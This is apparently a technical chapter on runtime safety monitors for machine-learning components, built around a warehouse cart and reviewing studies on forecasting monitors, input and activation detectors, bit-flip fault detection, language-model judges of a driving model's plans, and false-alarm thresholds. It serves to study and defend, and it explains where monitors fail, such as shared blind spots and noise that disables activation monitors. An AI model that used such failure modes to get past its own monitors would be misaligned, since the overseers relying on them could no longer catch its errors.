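All of these methods need equations for the machine, which a company that installs a supplier's learned component in a complicated vehicle may not have. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, trained a second network to forecast a safety measure from its recent values, the learned component's recent outputs and conditions such as the weather. In their main example, an aircraft taxiing along a runway used a camera-based network to estimate its distance from the centre line and had to stay within 5 m of it. The monitor forecast the deviation for the next 3 s, the minimum reaction time in the study, and warned if the forecast exceeded the limit.

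The forecast is a range of possible values with probabilities, so engineers can choose how cautious the monitor should be. If it warns when the median forecast breaks the limit, it treats the most central prediction as true. If it uses the 99.5% quantile, it warns even when the forecast gives a violation a chance of just over 0.5%. Sharifi and colleagues tested both choices with the best of four forecasting networks:

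| Requirement and forecast used | Violations predicted | Warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from centre line, median | 98.5% | 99.3% |
| Distance from centre line, 99.5% quantile | almost 100% | 92.4% |
| Heading, median | 61.8% | 80.4% |
| Heading, 99.5% quantile | 93.2% | 30.8% |

For the distance from the centre line, the extra caution had little downside. For the heading, it reduced missed violations from about 867 to 154 but increased false alarms from about 345 to 4,809, which is roughly six more false alarms for each additional violation caught. So many of the heading warnings were false partly because heading violations were rarer in the data. Forecasts for 12 s ahead were generally less accurate than those for 3 s.

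The best network produced a forecast in about 2 ms but needed up to 700 MB of graphics memory with the longest time windows. That much memory may be acceptable on a car's main computer, but it is too much for a small board like the one that runs the cart's monitor.

Later work has tried to make such predictions more reliable. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a monitor that predicts an aircraft's state a fixed time ahead and uses a statistical score to compare it with states from earlier failures. The monitor needs examples of failures but no formula for the safety limit. The team trained it on sets of 50 unsafe simulated flights. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) return to a model of the machine but learn it from data. The model consists of states and the probabilities of moving between them,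 and the monitor uses it to estimate the risk of an upcoming violation. They report better results than with monitors that use the data alone.

A forecast estimates whether a violation is coming, but a switching monitor has to determine whether the fallback can still prevent one. A violation may be coming while the fallback still has plenty of time to prevent it. It is more dangerous when the forecast shows no violation but it is already too late to brake. This can happen with a one-second forecast because the cart needs 1.58 s to stop from full speed. A forecast is therefore most useful as an early warning. It might be used to slow the cart when people ahead are moving unpredictably, while the protective distance still determines when to brake.

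## Detecting when the model's output cannot be trusted

The protective distance is calculated as if anything ahead of the cart were a person who might start walking. This rule fails where the cart has to touch something. Suppose a curtain of hanging plastic strips separates two halls of the warehouse, and the cart is meant to push through it at 0.5 m/s. The laser scanner detects the strips as an approaching surface, as it would a person standing still. If the monitor applies the distance rule, the cart cannot pass through the curtain. If the engineers make an exception for curtains, the monitor has to rely on the cart's neural network to recognise them. The monitor would then fail to protect a person in a pale coat whom the network mistook for a curtain.

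When the hazard depends on what an object is, the monitor has no correct answer to compare with the network's output. It can only check the surroundings, the image or the network itself for indirect signs that the output may be wrong.

### Three questions about one image

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) distinguishes three checks that engineers often confuse. An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks whether the system is still in the conditions it was designed for, for example whether the warehouse lights are on. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor checks whether the image resembles the training images. An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor looks for signs that this network is wrong about this image, whether or not the image is unusual.

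The answers can differ for the same image:

| What the camera records | Within the ODD? | Like the training images? | Is the network right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual curtain in normal light | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A new curtain with blue strips | Yes | No | Yes |
| A person in a pale coat in front of the curtain | Yes | Yes | No |
| The curtain under emergency lighting | No | No | Perhaps |

The blue curtain is unusual but harmless, because the network has learned enough about hanging strips to handle a new colour. An OOD monitor that rejects it raises a false alarm. The person in the pale coat is the dangerous case. Coats and curtains are both common in the training images, so the picture contains nothing unusual that would make an OOD monitor reject it.

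More training doesn't eliminate such ordinary errors. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, split a network's error rate into three parts. Let *e* be the error rate of the trained network, *e*₁ the lowest rate that any network of the same design could reach, and *e*₀ the lowest rate that any classifier at all could reach. Then:

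*e* = (*e* − *e*₁) + (*e*₁ − *e*₀) + *e*₀

Better training reduces the first part, and a better design reduces the second. The last part, *e*₀, remains when the correct answer is itself ambiguous, for example when the strips hide most of a person in an image and two people would label it differently. Only better data, such as images from a second angle, can reduce this part.

Dario and colleagues also sort monitors by what they examine. An ODD monitor applies fixed rules to measured quantities, often from sensors other than the camera, so engineers can verify it like any other rule. An OOD monitor examines only the input. They classify any monitor that uses the network's internal values or output as an OMS monitor, because a strange internal value may come from a strange image or from a misreading of a normal one. By this definition, many published "OOD detectors" are OMS monitors, and engineers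 should test them against the network's actual errors. A supplier's evidence that a detector can distinguish warehouse images from holiday photographs does not establish that it would catch the pale coat.

### Detectors and their costs

Most detectors belong to one of seven families. Ferreira and colleagues describe their strengths and costs, mostly without figures for edge hardware:

| Detector | What it checks | Main weakness | Cost on the device |
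|---|---|---|---|
| Input statistics | Brightness, noise or edges against the training images | Doesn't register new kinds of object | Low; no second network |
| Reconstruction error | How well a second network can compress and rebuild the image | May find different images difficult than the monitored network does | A second network runs on every image |
| Activation ranges | Values inside the network against those recorded in training | Nobody knows in advance which layer to use | Low for a few values, high for whole layers |
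| Confidence scores | The network's own score against a threshold | Can be high for wrong answers | Almost none |
| Temporal consistency | Whether objects flicker, jump or change label between frames | Doesn't detect a steady error | Low; stores a few past outputs |
| Ensembles | Whether several networks agree | Networks can share an error | One full run per network |
| Second sensor | Whether another sensor's data fit the output | Needs a task with a geometric side | Extra hardware, calibration and energy |

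An ensemble is often too slow for a small computer. If the cart's network needs 30 ms per image, five networks running one after another on the same accelerator need 150 ms, and the cart travels another 24 cm at full speed before their outputs can be compared. Running one network on five slightly altered copies of an image takes just as long. Activation monitors can save memory by storing only whether each unit was on or off, but this loses the finer detail.

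Temporal checks take little computation, but engineers have to design them for each task. One monitor that Ferreira and colleagues cite was built for objects that move in a regular cycle, as on a production line. It predicts where an object should be at each moment and discards detections elsewhere. Nothing in a warehouse aisle moves so predictably, but a monitor there could still flag an object whose label changes from "person" to "curtain" between consecutive frames.

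A second sensor can provide stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the same image. In one design, a laser scanner checks whether the shapes the network has outlined in an image match the measured distances. In another, a detector processes images from two cameras. If it finds an object in only one image, it may have missed that object in the other. But Ferreira and colleagues note that simple sensors can't check a purely semantic answer, such as an object's class.

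When Ferreira and others retested several detectors under common conditions, the results were unsatisfactory, even where the original papers had reported good performance. A cart builder therefore has to measure the chosen detector on the cart's own network and images rather than rely on published results.

### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues ran one monitor of each type in series on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The images were synthetic and came from Google Earth Studio. Of the 12,212 images in the original training set, 36% lay outside the ODD, and the team removed them so that the network would not learn from conditions in which it was not meant to be used. They then trained YOLOv5-n, a small object detector suited to real-time use, on 6,410 images of 22 runways and validated it on 1,458 images of five others. The test set contained 2,212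 images of 79 further runways, and some of these images lay outside the ODD.

Each image passed through these steps:

1. The ODD monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with six permitted ranges, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll of at most 10° to either side. In flight, these values would come from satellite navigation and motion sensors. The monitor could not check the weather because the dataset doesn't record it.
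2. The OOD monitor calculated brightness, saturation, the variety of pixel values and the amount of edges. It rejected the image if any of the four was extreme compared with the training images.
3. The network searched for the runway.
4. The OMS monitor compared values from the network's last layer before the output with "boxes", ranges that enclosed the values from correct detections in training. It rejected detections outside the boxes.

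An image counted as wrong if the network missed the runway or marked something else. A marked area was correct only if its overlap with the true one was at least 70% of the two areas combined. Without a monitor, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the images. (The reported recall of 0.781 would imply at least 21.9%, since each image contains one runway, so the figures don't match exactly.) The first three columns of results are from the experiment, and the last follows from them:

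| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% |
| ODD and OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 21% |
| ODD and OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27% |
| OOD and OMS | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 26% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% |

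The ODD and OOD monitors together reduce the residual hazard from 0.202 to 0.127, but they also reject correct outputs on 27.5% of all images. The ODD and OMS monitors achieve the same reduction while rejecting correct outputs on 20.3% of images. All three together catch about half of the errors but reject correct outputs on 31.1% of images. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other but leave too little availability for safety-critical use.

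The last column suggests that the ODD and OOD monitors together did little better than random rejection. They rejected 34.9% of the images. Rejecting the same share at random would catch 34.9% of the errors, for a safety gain of 0.070, and the two monitors achieved 0.074. The OMS monitor did much better than random. It rejected 10.6% of the images and achieved a gain of 0.040, compared with 0.021 for random rejection. Even with all three monitors, the network was wrong on 17.7% of the images they let through, compared with 20.2% without monitors.

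This comparison is somewhat unfair to the ODD monitor, which is meant to keep the system within conditions for which the engineers have evidence. A correct answer outside those conditions may be luck. The monitor also rejected a fifth of this test set, but an aircraft on a normal approach would be outside the permitted ranges less often. The OOD monitor's rejections are harder to justify. It rejected 19% of the images, perhaps because the 22 runways in its training data covered too little of the normal variation among runways.

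The OOD monitor performed very differently in a second test. Dario and colleagues altered the 2,212 test images with brightness changes, two kinds of blur, fog and noise, each at three strengths. The ODD monitor could not detect any of this because the aircraft's position and attitude stayed the same. Five of the fifteen cases show the range of results:

| Change to the images | Hazard without a monitor | OOD: residual hazard | OOD: availability cost | OMS: residual hazard | OMS: availability cost |
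|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 0.242 | 0.153 | 0.311 | 0.192 | 0.076 |
| Heavy fog | 0.293 | 0.012 | 0.666 | 0.213 | 0.090 |
| Medium frosted blur | 0.386 | 0.327 | 0.134 | 0.326 | 0.108 |
| Light noise | 0.319 | 0.000 | 0.679 | 0.280 | 0.114 |
| Heavy noise | 0.816 | 0.000 | 0.184 | 0.769 | 0.085 |

With light noise, the OOD monitor caught every error because it rejected almost every image, including the 68% that the network got right. Dario and colleagues accept this because such disturbances are rare, but it would be less acceptable on a cart whose camera produces a little noise every evening. Medium frosted blur hardly changed the four image statistics, and the monitor missed 85% of the errors.

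The OMS monitor was the most selective on normal images, but it missed 94% of the errors under heavy noise. It depends on the network's own values, which the noise also disturbs. Dario and colleagues therefore run the OOD monitor first, so that the OMS monitor mostly receives the kind of images it was built for.

### TERMon and damaged weights

A network can also fail on good images because its stored weights are damaged. Radiation, a faulty memory chip or a deliberate attack can flip individual bits, and the network still gives well-formed answers. *TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) describes a small hardware monitor that detects the effects of this damage on the network's behaviour.

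TERMon uses eight numbers per image. Two are the mean and standard deviation of the input. Two more are the first layer's mean activation and its share of zeros, and a fifth is the largest activation in a later layer. The other three are the highest class probability in the output, its lead over the second highest, and the entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes.

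Each number must stay within a range learned from normal operation. If *α* is the share of normal images that the monitor may reject and *d* is the number of features, each feature receives an equal part of this budget, half for each end of its range:

trusted range = from the *α*/(2*d*) quantile to the 1 − *α*/(2*d*) quantile

With *α* = 1% and *d* = 8, the range runs from the 0.0625th to the 99.9375th percentile. The total false alarm rate on the images used to set the ranges is therefore at most about 1%, which occurs when no two features raise a false alarm on the same image. On 8,000 new images, Sateesan and Dushku measured 1.03%. Each class has its own ranges, so an image that the network labels "truck" must also produce values typical of trucks. The ranges come from 50,000 training images in ten classes, which leaves only about three images per class beyond each limit, so a few odd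 images can shift it.

The monitor raises a flag if even one feature is outside its range. Sateesan and Dushku chose this rule because many faults show up in only one or two features, and a combined score dilutes their effect. When image contrast was strongly altered, checking only the input's standard deviation detected 82.4% of the images, while a statistical distance over all eight features detected 27.6%.

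The prototype implements the decision in programmable logic. The circuit compares each feature with 20 thresholds at once, the lower and upper limits of its range for each of the ten classes, and matches the 160 bits from all eight features against a stored pattern for the predicted class. This takes two clock cycles, or about 15 ns at the circuit's top speed, and uses about 7% of the chip's lookup tables. However, the two cycles don't include calculating the features, which the prototype still does on the ordinary processor. If that processor is overloaded, the decision comes late. A complete hardware version would have to extract the features in the circuit as well.

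Damaged weights affect every later image, so TERMon can wait for more evidence. It raises an alarm when it has flagged two of the last three images. If it flags each image independently with probability *p*, the chance of an alarm in any three images is:

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

For a healthy network with *p* = 0.0103, this is about 0.03%. For the least conspicuous harmful fault in the tests, with *p* = 0.665, the probability of an alarm within twelve images is at least 99%. A stricter rule of four flags in six images would cause one false alarm in about 9.2 million images and still catch that fault within twelve images 93.6% of the time. These figures assume that the flags are independent, but flags on successive frames from a cart's camera are not. If one frame of a dim aisle gets a false flag, the next one probably will too.

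To test the monitor TERMon, Sateesan and Dushku flipped between 1 and 500 random bits in a small image classifier. The number of flips was a poor predictor of the damage. Ten flips ruined the network in one series, while 200 had no effect in another. In the 32-bit version, ten of the 18 networks with flipped bits lost between 49.6 and 73.7 percentage points of accuracy. TERMon flagged 66.5–100% of their images, averaging 88.1%. In the eight harmless cases, it flagged about 1% of images, which is its normal rate. In an 8-bit version, it flagged every image from the five harmful cases, all of which had weights that had become NaN.

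Sateesan and Dushku describe this as detection in proportion to the impact, which is useful where a restart is disruptive, as on a satellite. A checksum of the weights would raise an alarm for harmless bit flips too. But every fault in the tests lowered accuracy by either at most 0.2 percentage points or at least 49.6, so the results don't show how TERMon would react to moderate damage, such as a drop of 5 points. The 18 networks in each version also came from just three series of flips.

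TERMon largely failed to flag unusual and manipulated images. It flagged 13.6% of photographs of house numbers, which the classifier had never been trained to recognise. Sateesan and Dushku also used two standard attacks that change an image slightly to make a network misclassify it. TERMon flagged 16.1% of successful attacks of one type and 1.3% of the other, the latter being barely above its false-alarm rate. It caught 76.2% of images with strongly altered contrast, but only 15.3% of those with heavy fog and less than 6% for every other kind of alteration.

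The reason is that some ordinary images are also difficult and, like the house numbers, produce low confidence and high entropy. A limit loose enough to accept 99% of ordinary images therefore accepts most of the unusual ones too. When Sateesan and Dushku computed the statistical distance from 232 features instead of eight, the share of house numbers it detected rose only from 4.9% to 5.4%.

The area under the ROC curve, a common summary score, can hide poor detection at low false-alarm rates. It is the probability that a detector rates a random unusual image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. Output entropy scored 0.836 on this measure but detected only 2.8% of the house numbers at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Engineers should therefore compare detectors by their detection rates at a false-alarm rate they can accept.

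### Training a monitor on degraded images

Fixed limits on separate features also miss harmful combinations. Slight haze and slight blur may each be harmless but together make a sign unreadable. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, train a second network to recognise such combinations, using a road-sign classifier as their example.

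They first degrade a set of clear images in controlled steps. For haze of strength *ε*, each pixel becomes:

new value = (1 − *ε*) × old value + *ε* × haze colour

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Combining five strengths of blur with five of the other degradation would give 25 degraded copies of the dataset. Vardal and colleagues then measure the classifier's accuracy on each copy and label every image in it based on that accuracy. The label allows normal driving if accuracy is above 70%, limits the vehicle's top speed if it is between 40% and 70%, and requires the vehicle to stop or hand over to a person if it is below 40%. The second network learns to predict this label from an image alone, so it doesn't need the correct classification during operation.

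Graded labels suit a machine that can slow down as well as stop, so the cart could drive at 1.0 m/s in dusty air instead of halting. But every image in a copy gets the same label, including those the classifier gets right. The monitor therefore learns to recognise poor viewing conditions, not individual mistakes. It would not react if the classifier missed a person in a pale coat in good light. It also learns only from the disturbances that engineers thought of simulating. The example thresholds from Vardal and colleagues would be far too lenient for the curtain, where 70% accuracy could mean that the cart drives into three people out of ten.

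### Language models as judges

Some recent driving models state in words what they are about to do, which gives a monitor something new to check. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) studies Alpamayo 1.5, an open 10-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA. At each planning step, the model produces a short explanation, such as "slow down for the red traffic light", and a path for the next 6.4 s. If the path doesn't match the explanation, the model has made an error.

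Yu and colleagues labelled by hand 150 pairs of explanations and paths from a driving simulator. A third of the explanations were unreliable, mostly because they mentioned things the images didn't support, such as a vehicle ahead that was really in the next lane. Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 did not match their paths. Of those 26 paths, 27% were unsafe, compared with 3% of the matching ones.

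To detect mismatches automatically, Yu and colleagues gave the explanation and the path to another model, the judge, which scored their agreement from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 counted as an alarm. The judges did much better when they also received the path's position relative to the lane, because a car that follows a bend otherwise seems to be changing lanes. The driving model plans ten times a second, so a judge that checks every plan has 100 ms:

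| Monitor | Mismatches caught (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | Median time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase-matching rules | 9 | 13 | 0.002 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model | 23 | 16 | 30.5 s |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a large language model | 21 | 7 | 3.75 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5, a large language model | 21 | 4 | Not measured |
| Jev 1.14, which picks an answer without writing text | 23 | 22 | 0.10 s |

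The language models that Yu and colleagues timed were far too slow. While DeepSeek checked one plan, the driving model would have produced 37 more. At 2.0 m/s the cart would travel 7.5 m in that time, beyond its protective distance of 4.47 m. Most of the delay came from the text that these models generate before they answer. Jev 1.14 does not generate such text and almost kept pace with the driving model, but it raised a false alarm on 30% of the matching pairs, and one check in twenty took longer than 0.156 s.

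None of these judges ran on edge hardware. Qwen3.5-4B ran alone on a data-centre graphics processor, and the other three ran on remote servers, so their times include the delay of a network link that a vehicle can't rely on. Yu and colleagues point out that successive plans overlap, so a monitor might not have to check every plan, but they don't establish how often it must check.

The judges were more useful than simple monitors that ignored the explanation. With the lane information, each judge flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths among the 100 pairs and raised 18 to 38 false alarms on the 91 safe ones. The better of two reconstruction-error monitors flagged three unsafe paths and raised 16 false alarms. A rule based on a two-second gap to other road users flagged four and raised 33. Nine unsafe paths are too few to rank the monitors with confidence, and Yu and colleagues say that stronger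 conventional monitors might do better. Each judge also flagged between seven and ten of 15 further unsafe paths from hazardous scenes.

These results also depend on people having removed the unreliable explanations before the judges saw the rest, which does not happen in operation. On the road, a third of the explanations might be wrong, so an alarm could mean that the path, the explanation, or both are wrong.

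### Shared blind spots

A judge of this kind checks whether the driving model's explanation and path agree, not whether they are right. If the model falsely detects a vehicle ahead and brakes for it, the explanation and path agree. The judge receives no camera image, so it can't detect that the road is empty. The two unsafe paths that the judges had no grounds to flag were consistent in this way. On the cart, a network that mistakes a person for a curtain, states in its output that it will pass through the curtain and then does so would also be consistent.

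Other learned monitors can fail on the same inputs as the network if they share its camera, rely on its training images or read its internal values. A smeared lens spoils the image for both, although the monitor may detect the smear. If nobody in the training images wears a pale coat, the network and a second network trained on the same images may both fail on a person who does. Activation monitors, which read the network's internal values, depend on it most closely, as the runway experiment showed under heavy noise.

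Ferreira and colleagues point out that two networks trained on the same data may learn different features. A separate monitor network may then catch some errors that the first network can't detect in its own output, but it may also reject images that the first network handles well and accept images that it gets wrong. The OOD monitor in the runway experiment was independent of the network in this way, and it rejected 20% of the images that the network got wrong and 19% of those that it got right. A useful monitor has to fail on different images from the network and still respond to the network's errors.

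The cart's engineers can avoid much of this difficulty by using the laser scanner to check for the curtain. Curtains stay in the same doorways, so the cart's map can store their locations. The monitor allows the exception only at those locations, and only if the scanner measures an unbroken flat surface across the whole doorway. A person in front of the strips interrupts that surface, whatever colour their coat is, and the normal distance rule applies again. The monitor can also require the network's curtain label, but that label alone can no longer switch off the protection. Someone standing directly behind the strips remains hidden from both the laser and the camera, so the doorway needs its own sensor on the far side.

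## Setting the trigger without too many false alarms

The protective distance determines when the cart's monitor must brake, but the monitor's readings are imperfect. Dust, a reflective strip on the floor or a loose flap of plastic wrap can make the scanner detect an obstacle that isn't there. Checks on camera images tend to be even less reliable. At 20 checks a second, the monitor has 72,000 chances an hour to raise a false alarm.

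### Why most warnings are false

Suppose the monitor gives a false warning in 0.1% of safe checks. That sounds accurate, but it means 72 false warnings an hour. Suppose also that one check in 100,000 is really dangerous and that the monitor catches 95% of those. It then gives 0.68 correct warnings an hour, so less than 1% of its warnings are real. Let *d* be the share of checks that are dangerous, *c* the share of those that the monitor catches, and *f* the share of safe checks with a false warning. Then:

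share of warnings that are real = *dc* / (*dc* + (1 − *d*)*f*)

Few warnings are real because the base rate, *d*, is low. Warning on every dangerous check would raise the share of real warnings only from 0.94% to 0.99%, while cutting false warnings to a tenth would raise it to 8.7%. For half of the warnings to be real, the monitor could give only one false warning in about 105,000 safe checks.

A test with many dangerous cases hides how large a share of a monitor's alarms will be false in normal use. *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) describes a monitor for a network that inspects welds at a Renault plant. The monitor flags images that are too dark, too bright or blurred. LNE, an independent French test laboratory, evaluated it on 11,000 images. Depending on the type of image defect, the monitor caught 90–100% of the bad images, but only 68–79%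 of its alarms were correct.

Kaakai and Raffi consider this too many false alarms, and the share of alarms that are false could be much higher in the plant. They don't report how many of the test images were bad. If half were, the results for vertical blur would imply false alarms on 42% of the good images. In a plant where one image in 100 is blurred, only about 2% of the alarms would then be correct.

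### Limits to set before tuning

Engineers should set two limits before reducing false alarms. The first is the largest share of hazards the monitor is allowed to miss, which comes from the hazard analysis. The second is the latest moment at which triggering is still useful, which comes from the protective distance and the timing budget. Among the triggers that meet both limits, they then choose the one with the fewest false alarms.

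Suppose the engineers accept at most one missed hazard in 100 dangerous approaches. A sensitive trigger misses 0.2% and causes 40 false alarms an hour, a moderate one misses 0.9% and causes six an hour, and a relaxed one misses 3% and causes one every two hours. The engineers have to choose the moderate trigger because it causes the fewest false alarms within their limit, even though the warehouse staff would prefer the relaxed one. Setting the limit first matters because staff experience false alarms every day, while a missed hazard may not show up for months. If the team instead adjusts the threshold until staff stop complaining, the monitor may miss more hazards than the engineers would accept.

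If six false alarms an hour are still too many, the engineers need a better sensor or a slower cart. Slowing the cart gives the monitor more time to confirm a warning. At 2.0 m/s, the cart must brake as soon as someone is 4.47 m away. At 1.0 m/s, the protective distance is only 2.15 m, so a monitor that detects someone at 4.47 m has about 0.9 s to take more readings before the cart must brake, even if the person is walking towards it.

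### Thresholds from costs

If the monitor can estimate the probability *p* that a situation is dangerous, engineers can derive a threshold from the costs of the two errors. Let *C*F be the cost of a false alarm and *C*M the cost of a missed hazard. Stopping costs (1 − *p*)*C*F on average, and carrying on costs *pC*M. Stopping is therefore cheaper when:

*p* > *C*F / (*C*F + *C*M)

If a missed hazard is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the monitor should stop the cart whenever the probability of a hazard exceeds about 0.01%. In the first example, 0.94% of warnings were real, which is far above this threshold, so the monitor should stop the cart for every warning even though about 99 of 100 stops would be unnecessary.

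However, the formula assumes that each stop does a fixed amount of harm, regardless of how many others occur. If every stop takes 20 s, 72 false alarms an hour add up to 24 minutes of downtime. Staff who lose that much time may look for a way to switch off the monitor, and it would then miss every hazard.

The threshold also works only if the monitor's probabilities are calibrated. Of the situations where it estimates a 0.01% probability of danger, about one in 10,000 must be dangerous. A network's confidence scores usually aren't calibrated this way. Suppose the monitor estimates 0.005% when the true probability is 0.05%. It lets the cart continue, although the expected cost of continuing is five times the cost of stopping.

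Calibration is hard to verify for rare dangers. Among 100,000 situations that each have an estimated 0.01% chance of danger, engineers would expect only ten dangerous ones, and repeated checks of the same approach don't count as separate situations. Calibration also depends on the base rate. If the warehouse hires more staff and dangerous approaches become ten times as common, the odds of danger at a given reading also become about ten times as high, but the monitor still reports the old probability.

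A cost-based threshold is therefore better suited to frequent, mild problems, such as a dusty camera that may need cleaning. For collisions, the engineers can rely on the protective distance, which doesn't require them to estimate a probability or put a price on an injury.

### Waiting for several warnings

A persistence rule requires several warnings within a short time before the monitor acts. If the rule requires three warnings in a row, and each check independently has a 0.001 probability of a false warning, the probability of three false warnings in a row is 0.001³, or one in a billion. At 72,000 checks an hour, this gives about one false alarm every 14,000 hours.

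But successive false warnings, like TERMon's flags, are rarely independent, because whatever caused the first one, such as a flap of plastic in front of the scanner, is usually still there 50 ms later. If the monitor still gives 72 false warnings an hour, but each has a 50% chance of being followed by another, the warnings come in 36 bursts an hour with an average length of two. A quarter of the bursts last at least three checks, so the monitor raises nine false alarms an hour, 125,000 times as many as it would if the warnings were independent.

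The table compares three rules and counts each burst as one alarm. The second column assumes that the monitor detects a real hazard with a probability of 95% at each check, independently of the other checks:

| Rule | Hazards caught by the third check | False alarms per hour, independent warnings | False alarms per hour, warnings in bursts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One warning | 99.99% | 72 | 36 |
| Two warnings in three checks | 99.3% | 0.14 | 18 |
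| Three warnings in a row | 85.7% | 0.00007 | 9 |

The three-in-a-row rule delays about one in seven real alarms beyond the third check, because a single missed reading restarts the count. The two-in-three rule, which TERMon also uses, tolerates one missed reading but causes twice as many false alarms when warnings come in bursts. To choose between them, engineers need to know how long the bursts last, which they can measure from the logs but can't infer from the overall rate of false warnings.

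Waiting for two extra checks also increases the protective distance. The checks take 100 ms, and in that time a cart at full speed and a person walking towards it get 0.36 m closer, so the distance grows from 4.47 to 4.83 m. If the engineers add the persistence rule but keep the old distance, the cart can still be moving at about 0.2 m/s when it reaches the person. If the scanner misses the hazard once, the cart needs still more distance.

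Kaakai and Raffi argue that a monitor can wait before triggering because a single wrong prediction cannot cause a serious accident in a system without single points of failure. They are more concerned about errors that persist, because another component may fail in the meantime. They propose checks on the present, the recent past and the near future, since some faults, such as an output that starts to oscillate, show up only over several cycles. They had results only for the check on the present, so the experiment doesn't establish how much the other two would help. Their argument also depends on other protection while the monitor waits. If the monitor is the only component that can stop the cart, the distance the cart travels during the delay has to fit within the protective distance.

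### Combining two detectors

With two detectors, the monitor can act when either one gives a warning or only when both do. Suppose each gives a false warning in 0.1% of safe checks and misses 5% of dangerous ones, and their errors are independent:

| Rule | False warnings per hour | Dangerous checks missed |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 72 | 5% |
| Either | 144 | 0.25% |
| Both | 0.07 | 9.75% |

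With two detectors, triggering the monitor when either one fires suits severe hazards, and requiring both to fire suits mild ones. If the detectors' errors have a common cause, such as dust on a shared window, each rule performs more like a single detector.

The runway experiment by Dario and colleagues lets us estimate the size of this effect. They used the "either" rule, rejecting an image if any monitor flagged it. Adding the individual results for the ODD and OMS monitors and subtracting their combined results gives the result for images that both flagged: a safety gain of about 0.012 and an availability cost of about 0.022.

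The "both" rule would therefore have caught only about 6% of the network's errors, compared with 37% for "either". If the monitors' false alarms had been independent, the availability cost under "both" would have been about 0.013. The actual figure was about 1.7 times that, even though one monitor checked the aircraft's position and the other checked the network's internal values. An image taken from an unusual position may also produce unusual internal values, even when the network finds the runway.

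### Cumulative sums for slow faults

A persistence rule ignores readings just below the threshold, even if there are hundreds of them. A cumulative-sum test adds up small deviations instead. With *x* for the latest deviation from normal, *k* for an allowance and *S* for the sum, the monitor computes after each reading:

new *S* = max(0, old *S* + *x* − *k*)

The monitor raises an alarm when the sum *S* exceeds a limit *h*. Normal scatter keeps pulling the sum back to zero, while a lasting shift pushes it up. Engineers often set *k* to half the shift they want to detect.

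Suppose the cart's monitor records how many centimetres further the cart travels during each hard stop than it did with new brakes. The engineers want to detect a shift of 3 cm, so they set *k* to 1.5 cm and *h* to 8 cm:

| Stop | Extra distance (cm) | Sum (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 5 | 6.0 |
| 7 | 3 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 4 | 10.0 |

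The monitor raises an alarm after the eighth stop, although no single stop was more than 5 cm too long. A higher *h* causes fewer false alarms but delays detection. Engineers usually choose *h* by calculating or simulating the average time between false alarms. That calculation assumes they know the mean and scatter of normal readings and how strongly successive readings depend on each other.

A harmless change can break these assumptions. If a new floor coating lengthens every stop by 2 cm, the sum rises by 0.5 cm per stop on average and eventually triggers a false alarm. The engineers then have to confirm that the brakes are sound and, after that, measure a new baseline.

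A cumulative sum can also monitor a learned component. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* mentions a detector by Rao and colleagues that uses one to recognise failures of robot-control models, with a threshold calibrated on successful runs. The method suits faults that develop over many readings, but it would usually be too slow to respond to a person stepping into the aisle.

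### Conformal thresholds from safe trips

Engineers often set a threshold so that a certain share of single checks exceeds it, but even a small share can cause false warnings on most trips. A two-minute trip on the cart contains 2,400 checks. If 0.1% of checks gave false warnings, independently of one another, 91% of safe trips would have at least one. Conformal calibration instead sets a limit for the whole trip.

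The cart's engineers could use it for a score that measures how unusual the network's behaviour is. The procedure is:

1. Record 999 safe trips that the engineers did not use to develop the score.
2. Note the highest score in each trip.
3. Sort these 999 values and take the 990th smallest as the threshold.
4. Raise an alarm in later trips when the score exceeds the threshold.

If no two scores are equal, nine of the 999 recorded trips exceed the threshold. To allow for the limited sample, the method adds one imaginary trip that raises an alarm, which gives (9 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 1%. A new safe trip has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, on average over all the sets of trips the engineers might have recorded. At 30 trips an hour, that is at most one false alarm every 3.3 hours on average. With fewer than 99 recorded trips, no threshold among the recorded scores can guarantee the 1% limit,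 because the imaginary alarm alone puts the calculated rate above 1%.

The false-alarm limit holds only on average, so an unlucky set of recordings can produce a threshold that is too low. A stricter version keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit for all but a small share of possible sets of recordings. For 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1%, an exact binomial calculation would allow only four alarms among the 999 trips. This requires a higher threshold, so the monitor misses more real problems.

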